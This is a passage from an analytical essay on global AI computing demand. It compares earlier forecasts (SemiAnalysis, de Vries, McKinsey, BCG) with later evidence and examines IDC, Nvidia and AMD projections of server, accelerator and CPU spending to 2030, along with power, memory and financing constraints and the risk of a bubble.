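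Moving such features to phones and laptops would barely reduce the load on data centres, since even the generous estimates for Copilot and Google's search summaries were only a few per cent of a large AI company's capacity. Agents account for more of the demand and are much harder to move. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 336 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, more than ten times what a good laptop has.

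Public token counts may understate the use of small models. *State of AI* shows small models losing share on OpenRouter but warns that people often run them on their own machines, where marketplaces don't record their use.

### Tasks that need no better model

A task is saturated when a more capable model would no longer do it noticeably better. Demirer and colleagues found that people mostly use models well below the best available for translation and role-play, while programmers use models close to the best. Saturation may be starting to affect spending too. Citadel Securities linked a recent fall in an index of language-model spending to customers choosing cheaper models where they don't need the best.

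More efficient models reduce the computing needed for a saturated task. Suppose a company's employees press the summary button 20,000 times a day, and next year each summary needs a fifth of the computing. They won't press it 100,000 times, because they still have the same number of customers to call. The company keeps its model or switches to a smaller one, and the computing for that feature falls by nearly 80%. People's time also seems to limit the use of most of the AI features that Huang expected companies to add to their products. Vendors could still raise the total for a while by adding features or generating summaries that nobody asked for.

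Coding agents have no such obvious limit. If an agent costs a fifth as much, a programmer can leave five running overnight for the same money, trying different fixes. According to Stewart, Epoch AI's upper estimate was that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running if they all used cheap models. On OpenRouter, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year.

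## How have forecasts fared, and what do they now say about 2030?

Forecasters have to guess how users, calls, tokens and computing per token will change over several years, even though economists can't yet say how much more AI people use as it gets cheaper. Early forecasters mostly imagined generative AI being added to things people already did, such as searching the web or drafting emails. Huang described the same mechanism in 2023, so the accuracy of their forecasts also tests his explanation.

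### An AI answer for every web search

In February 2023 analysts at SemiAnalysis worked out what Google would need to run a model like ChatGPT on every search. They estimated that OpenAI was answering 195 million requests a day with 28,936 Nvidia A100s (the GPU generation before the H100), or about 6,700 per GPU. At that rate, Google would need 4.1 million GPUs to handle an assumed 320,000 searches a second, or 28 billion a day, and the servers and networking would cost over $100 billion.

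Alex de Vries, a Dutch data scientist known for estimating Bitcoin's electricity use, estimated how much electricity those machines would use in the journal *Joule* that October. About 513,000 servers drawing 6.5 kilowatts each would use 80 gigawatt-hours a day, or 29 TWh a year, roughly as much as Ireland. De Vries doubted that Google would install them soon, because the chips were scarce and expensive.

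Google has since added AI answers to search, but every input to the estimate now looks too high.

| | 2023 estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a day | 28 billion | 14 billion |
| Share that get a new AI answer | All | A third (a guess) |
| Electricity per answer | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |
| Electricity a day | 80 GWh | 1.4 GWh |

The 2023 total was nearly 60 times too high, mostly because the energy per answer fell about tenfold. Yet the same estimate was too low as a guide to how much computing hardware Google would buy. Its 4.1 million A100s equal about 1.3 million H100s, since an A100 does about a third as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025, and search summaries probably took under 2% of their power.

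De Vries also made a supply-side estimate, expecting Nvidia to ship 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. He calculated that one year's output would use 85 to 134 TWh a year at full power. Buyers took about 514,000 GPU servers in the second quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of two million a year, though IDC's count includes other makers and may treat one rack as 18 servers. The estimate was a little low, but far closer than the one based on web searches.

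### McKinsey's 25 × 10³⁰ operations

McKinsey's *Generative AI*, an article for chip-industry executives, estimates that generative AI will need 25 × 10³⁰ operations in 2030, presumably per year. Consumers will account for about 70% of that and businesses for 30%.

For consumers, the consultants assumed that each smartphone user would make ten simple requests a day, such as drafting an email, and some advanced ones, such as summarising long documents. The total is about twice the 28 billion web searches a day they expected in 2030. The number of interactions is half as large in the conservative scenario and 50% higher in the accelerated one.

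These inputs imply about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations for each of the 56 billion daily interactions, if half of the consumer total goes to training models and half to running them. That is more than 800 times as many as the customer summary needs. A series of text prompts would need far fewer, so people would have to be generating video or running agents in a large share of their interactions.

McKinsey's total may have held up better than its explanation because McKinsey started from the number of wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) that the industry could deliver. The accelerators in use at the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents, could do roughly 10³⁰ operations a year running nonstop. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 25 × 10³⁰ operations a year in 2029, or in early 2030 if the chips run at half speed.

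McKinsey's forecast of how businesses would adopt AI now looks too cautious. In its base case, companies take 18 years to reach 90% adoption. Programmers have moved much faster than that, judging by Anthropic's revenue, which grew twelvefold in a year. McKinsey also expected few companies to use AI to extract findings from large, unstructured material such as medical scans, because the computing would cost too much compared with the labour it saved. Prices have since fallen enough that this is almost certainly no longer true for text.

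### BCG's 34%

Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI’s Impact on Computing Power*, asked whether generative AI would make computing scarce. The study came from the consulting firm BCG's research institute and the newsletter Exponential View. To test the idea, the researchers chose high figures for demand and moderate ones for supply. For 2028 they assumed:

- A fifth of small and medium-sized companies, 30% of large ones and a fifth of government bodies use generative AI substantially.
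- Every employee in those organisations has one agent task a day. It takes 500,000 tokens in 2025 and 2 million by 2028, a growth rate copied from mobile data traffic.
- Employees also use models directly, starting at 10,000 tokens a day.
- Meta's 3.3 billion users each see 30 advertisements a day with AI-made pictures and captions.
- Consumers use 15% as much as organisations, a ratio borrowed from Microsoft Office's revenue.
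- Each token of a person's prompt passes through 5 trillion parameters, and each token of an agent's through 3 trillion.

Demand was about 2 × 10³⁰ operations, which the researchers described as 34% of the AI computing available in data centres. Their published figure for supply is about 4 × 10³⁰, so the share should be closer to half, and rounding doesn't explain all of the difference.

The forecasters were right that agents would produce most of the demand, which was not obvious in September 2024, but they probably underestimated how soon. The 2 × 10³⁰ operations they forecast for 2028 would process about 28 quadrillion tokens a month, assuming 3-trillion-parameter models and two operations per parameter per token. In July 2026, AMD's Lisa Su said in the keynote *Advancing AI 2026* (2026) that the world was already consuming more than 35 quadrillion tokens a month, nearly 160 times as many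 as two years earlier. She didn't explain how the tokens were counted. Her figure is about eleven times what Google reported for May, and it may include many cached tokens, which need little computation.

Computing per token moved in the opposite direction. If those 35 quadrillion tokens passed through models with 100 billion active parameters, a year of them would need about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, one twenty-fourth of the BCG figure. The leading companies don't publish the size of their models, so the gap could be much smaller, but it would have to be far smaller still for the 5 trillion figure to be right.

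Azhar and colleagues based their supply estimate on SemiAnalysis's survey of chip production up to the end of 2025 and assumed growth of 60% a year after that. Their estimate for 2028 has held up well. If the present fleet grows 2.6-fold a year and runs at the half speed they assumed, it would do about 5 × 10³⁰ operations in 2028.

The study concluded that computing would stay plentiful, but cloud companies have been short of capacity throughout 2026. The study was wrong partly because it compared supply with demand from inference alone, while training, research and advertisement ranking use the same chips.

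The two consultancies also disagreed about who would use AI. McKinsey forecast that consumers would make up 70% of demand, while BCG put their share at only about an eighth, excluding advertisements. Recent spending fits BCG's view better, since much of the growth seems to come from coding agents. Neither study allowed for the CPU servers that agents would need.

### What IDC, Nvidia and the International Energy Agency expect

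IDC forecasts that the world will spend $1.58 trillion on servers in 2030, three and a half times as much as in 2025. It expects sales to grow by about half in 2026, to either $685 billion or $702 billion (IDC gives both figures), and by 45.5% in 2027, to $1.02 trillion. Under this forecast, growth would then slow sharply, to an average of about 16% a year through 2030.

Forecasts of this market have been much too low. In 2023 Omdia expected it to be worth nearly $196 billion in 2027, but buyers spent $289 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. In 2025 IDC predicted that AI infrastructure spending would reach $758 billion in 2029. If accelerated servers keep their 69% share, they will bring in about $700 billion in 2027, close to what IDC predicted for 2029.

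IDC's summary doesn't split its 2030 total of $1.58 trillion between accelerated and ordinary servers. For spending on accelerated servers to be ten times spending on ordinary ones, ordinary servers would have to bring in no more than $144 billion. That is 30% below the $206 billion annual rate at which they were selling in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC has been raising its forecast for them.

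Nvidia expects companies to be spending $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, while AMD's own figure is about $1 trillion. When a Barclays analyst asked about the gap in December 2025, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, said that AMD counts only chips it could sell, which means accelerators, CPUs and networking (AMD, 2025). Nvidia's figure also covers the rest of the data centre, so the gap reflects different definitions more than different levels of optimism.

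The International Energy Agency expected much less growth in electricity use, at 30% a year for accelerated servers and about 9% for conventional ones. Accelerated servers would grow from roughly 65 TWh in 2024 and conventional servers from roughly 185 TWh, with both reaching about 310 TWh in 2030. Counting accelerated servers as AI, AI would then use half of server electricity. The rough estimate from sales data puts that share at around 45% in mid-2026. If that is right, it will probably reach half in 2027, three years earlier than the agency forecast.

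### How AMD's forecast for CPUs nearly quadrupled

No forecast has moved as fast as AMD's for server CPUs.

| When AMD gave it | Server CPU sales in 2030 | Growth a year | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | | $500 billion in 2028 |
| November 2025 | About $60 billion | 18% | Over $1 trillion in 2030, including CPUs and networking |
| May 2026 | Over $120 billion | Over 35% | |
| July 2026 | About $220 billion | Over 50% | About $1.4 trillion in 2030 |

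All the CPU forecasts start from sales of about $26 billion in 2025. In eight months, the CPU forecast for 2030 rose 3.7-fold, while the accelerator forecast rose by perhaps half.

On the May call, Su said AMD had arrived at $120 billion by asking customers for their long-term forecasts and separately analysing the work that the chips would do (AMD, 2026). At a conference in early June, Hu said the company felt "pretty good about more than 120 billion", and the interviewer pointed out that Huang was already talking about $200 billion (AMD, 2026). Seven weeks later, AMD's forecast had risen to $220 billion.

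Adding up customers' forecasts is a sensible method, but it works badly in a shortage. A cloud company that fears getting only half of what it orders has a reason to ask for twice as much, and to ask two suppliers. Hu's interviewer suggested that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, limits such double counting because nearly everybody's orders end up there. AMD's head of investor relations, Matt Ramsay, agreed that TSMC was disciplined. This check helps with orders for 2027, but customers haven't ordered anything for 2030.

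AMD's forecasts for the near future have been too low. In May it forecast that its server CPU sales would grow more than 70% in the second quarter, and they did. Third-quarter sales beat its forecast. In August it predicted growth of over 70% for 2027, and by November, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), it was talking about a doubling. CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* (2026) quotes AMD's CEO, Lisa Su, telling analysts in August that CPUs were scarce "because much of this demand was unforecast". Since AMD didn't foresee 2026 demand in 2025, it can't know much about demand in 2030.

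AMD has an obvious interest in a large forecast. It had 46% of server CPU revenue in early 2026 and has told investors it aims for more than half. Half of $220 billion is $110 billion a year, whereas AMD's total revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A large forecast also helps persuade TSMC to reserve factory space. AMD sells accelerators too, though, so it gains less than a pure CPU maker would from exaggerating CPU demand at the expense of accelerators.

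### AI against everything else, in AMD's figures

Slides from AMD (2026) give sales of accelerators and CPUs for 2025 and 2030. Accelerators outsold CPUs by 7.7 to one in 2025 ($200 billion against $26 billion) and would outsell them by 6.4 to one in 2030. By this measure, AI would be slightly further from dwarfing general-purpose computing in 2030 than in 2025, even though accelerator sales would grow sevenfold.

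Counting by purpose requires splitting the CPU market. AMD divides it into general-purpose servers, host CPUs for accelerators and CPUs for agents, but gives no figures for each. In June, when the 2030 forecast was still $120 billion, Hu agreed that CPUs for agents would make up more than 50% of the market. If they accounted for $60 billion of that forecast and most of the $100 billion AMD added in July, their share would now be around two-thirds. This is an inference, as AMD itself has said only "over 50%" and "majority".

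| Assumption | AI | Other work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, by hardware | $200 billion | $26 billion | 7.7 |
| 2030, by hardware | $1,400 billion | $220 billion | 6.4 |
| 2030, by purpose, agents use half of the CPUs | $1,510 billion | $110 billion | 14 |
| 2030, by purpose, agents use two-thirds | $1,547 billion | $73 billion | 21 |
| 2030, by purpose, only general-purpose CPUs count as other work | $1,574 billion | $46 billion | 34 |

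The ratio of 21 to one is too low in one respect, because it counts host CPUs as general-purpose computing although they exist only to serve accelerators. The table's last row corrects this. Su said in May that the general-purpose part was growing at a "low double-digit" rate. At 12% a year, it would grow from $26 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2030. The $26 billion includes every server CPU sold in 2025, so on AMD's assumptions the 2030 figure would be smaller.

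AMD's categories don't quite divide sales by purpose, though. Hu explained that general-purpose sales, which used to grow by single-digit percentages, are now growing faster partly because agents send more work to ordinary databases. Some of the $46 billion would therefore exist only because of AI.

The bigger problem is that these figures cover only chips, and the rest of an ordinary server costs far more than its CPU. In 2025 companies spent about $134 billion on non-AI servers, about five times the $26 billion they spent on all server CPUs. They spent about $310 billion on AI servers, roughly 1.5 times what the accelerators in them cost. AI spending was therefore 7.7 times other spending for chips, but 2.3 times for complete servers.

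The same adjustment to the 2030 figures gives AI about $2.5 trillion and other work about $370 billion. This assumes that agents' CPU servers cost twice as much as their processors, as in the earlier example of a CPU rack. The ratio of AI to other work falls from 21 to about 7, below the threshold of ten. Counting the host CPUs with AI would raise it above ten again.

Those servers would cost $2.8 trillion, far more than the $1.58 trillion IDC expects. The chips in AMD's forecast alone would come to $1.62 trillion, slightly more than IDC's figure for complete servers. Either AMD's forecast is too high or IDC's is too low, and IDC's forecasts have already looked low beside Nvidia's 2026 revenue. If IDC is right and accelerated servers keep 69% of the market, accelerator sales would be about $700 billion, half of AMD's forecast.

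AMD's forecast for agents also looks high compared with measurements of agents at work. If agents take two-thirds of the CPU market, buyers would spend about ten cents on agents' CPUs for each dollar of accelerators. Amazon's sandboxes for training coding agents cost 1.7 to 4.0 cents for each dollar of GPU rental. For AMD to be right, either agents will need three to six times as much CPU work per accelerator as Amazon has found, or companies will leave many of their CPUs idle. Agents that mostly run business software might need that much CPU work.

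### Power and buildings

AMD expects companies to buy $1.4 trillion of accelerators in 2030. At Huang's estimate of $30 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt, those accelerators would need about 47 gigawatts of new data centres. All the world's data centres drew an average of 47 gigawatts in 2024.

The International Energy Agency forecasts that data centres will add about 60 gigawatts of average demand over six years, or ten a year. The two figures could both be right if equipment became nearly five times as expensive per gigawatt. Its price has risen with each generation, but only by 20% to 50%. If the price doubled by 2030, companies would still need 23 gigawatts, more than twice what the agency expects in a year.

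Azhar and colleagues already thought in 2024 that electricity would run short before chips did. If every operation ran on an A100, as they assumed, their 2 × 10³⁰ operations would take about 440 TWh, more than all data centres used in 2024. Newer chips need much less electricity per operation, which is the main reason electricity hasn't been a tighter limit.

Grid connections take years to build, and the International Energy Agency warned that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects could face delays. Suppliers claim to know where their chips will go over the next year or so, but nobody has a list of sites for 2030. When an analyst asked in November whether customers had the land and financing for about 3 gigawatts of AMD equipment in 2027, Su replied that AMD knew which data centres and locations the GPUs would go to, according to Kovar.

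### Memory and chip factories

Rising memory prices slow purchases but inflate the forecasts, which are measured in dollars. IDC expects server revenue to grow about 54% in 2026 but the number of servers to grow only about 12%. Some of that gap comes from better-equipped servers, but if memory prices fell, the $1.58 trillion forecast could shrink while companies bought just as much computing.

McKinsey largely expected the memory problem. It estimated that by 2030 generative AI would need three to nine new factories for advanced processors and four to 18 for DRAM. Azhar and colleagues put the cost of a chip factory at $20 billion in 2023, so the 27 factories in the high case would cost $540 billion. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone, so the industry could fund the factories. But they take years to build, and earlier gluts have made memory makers wary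 of adding too much capacity.

Processors are scarce as well. Ramsay said in June that TSMC's 3-nanometre production, used for many of the newest chips, was tight. A single event could also disrupt supply. IDC lists a prolonged escalation in the Middle East among its main risks, and Azhar and colleagues pointed to the industry's dependence on TSMC in Taiwan and on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

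### Who pays

If accelerator sales grow at a steady rate from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, companies will buy about $3.7 trillion of them from 2026 through 2030. Written off over five years, those chips would cost their owners about $750 billion a year by 2030. That is slightly more than the four largest cloud companies' combined capital budgets for 2026, and the $750 billion excludes buildings, electricity, networks, staff and profit.

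Customers would have to spend well over that amount on AI every year, or the owners would have to earn it in other ways, such as better-targeted advertising. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's AI business was earning $37 billion a year in April. So AI companies need perhaps ten times as much revenue in four years. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than that in one year, but a company has far more room to grow from $1.4 billion a quarter than from $17 billion.

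### Is it a bubble?

People who think so can point to that gap and to how some of the purchases are financed. AMD announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic in the same week that Anthropic agreed to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. OpenAI and Meta have warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares on favourable terms, and Hu said they would share in the gains as they bought more chips and the share price rose. Such deals make sales look more independent than they are. If one large AI company ran into trouble, its supplier could lose both a customer and an investment.

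The cloud companies' free cash flow has fallen 70% in a year, so more of their spending now depends on lenders. AI chips also lose value quickly because a new generation arrives about every year. IDC lists doubts about the return on hyperscalers' spending among its main risks.

Investors can lose money even when demand grows strongly, if forecasts overstate that growth. This happened in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Executives repeatedly said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, and companies laid fibre-optic cable to match. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was doubling about once a year, which is still very fast. Many of the builders went bankrupt, and most of their fibre lay unused for years.

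The reply is that AI capacity, unlike that fibre, is in use. Cloud companies have customers waiting, rents for GPUs released in 2020 were rising in March, and Anthropic's sales come from customers who pay by the token and can stop at any time. The AI forecasts that investors relied on have also mostly been too low, whereas the telecoms forecasts were too high. The reply seems convincing for 2027, for which suppliers have orders and sites. It is much weaker for 2030, because a shortage today is poor evidence of demand after four more years of building.

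The deals between suppliers and AI companies are also small compared with the total. Even if AMD's $5 billion were all spent on AMD chips, it would buy less than 3% of the accelerators that companies bought in 2025. The larger risk is that customers like AI but won't pay $750 billion a year for it.

A crash would shrink AI's lead but might not end it. If companies bought half as many accelerators in 2030 as AMD expects, and half as many CPUs for agents, while other CPU spending stayed the same, AI's lead in chip sales by hardware would fall from 6.4:1 to about 5:1. By purpose, it would fall from 21:1 to about 11:1, and in complete servers from about 7:1 to 3:1. Machines already installed would keep running, probably at lower prices, as the fibre eventually did.
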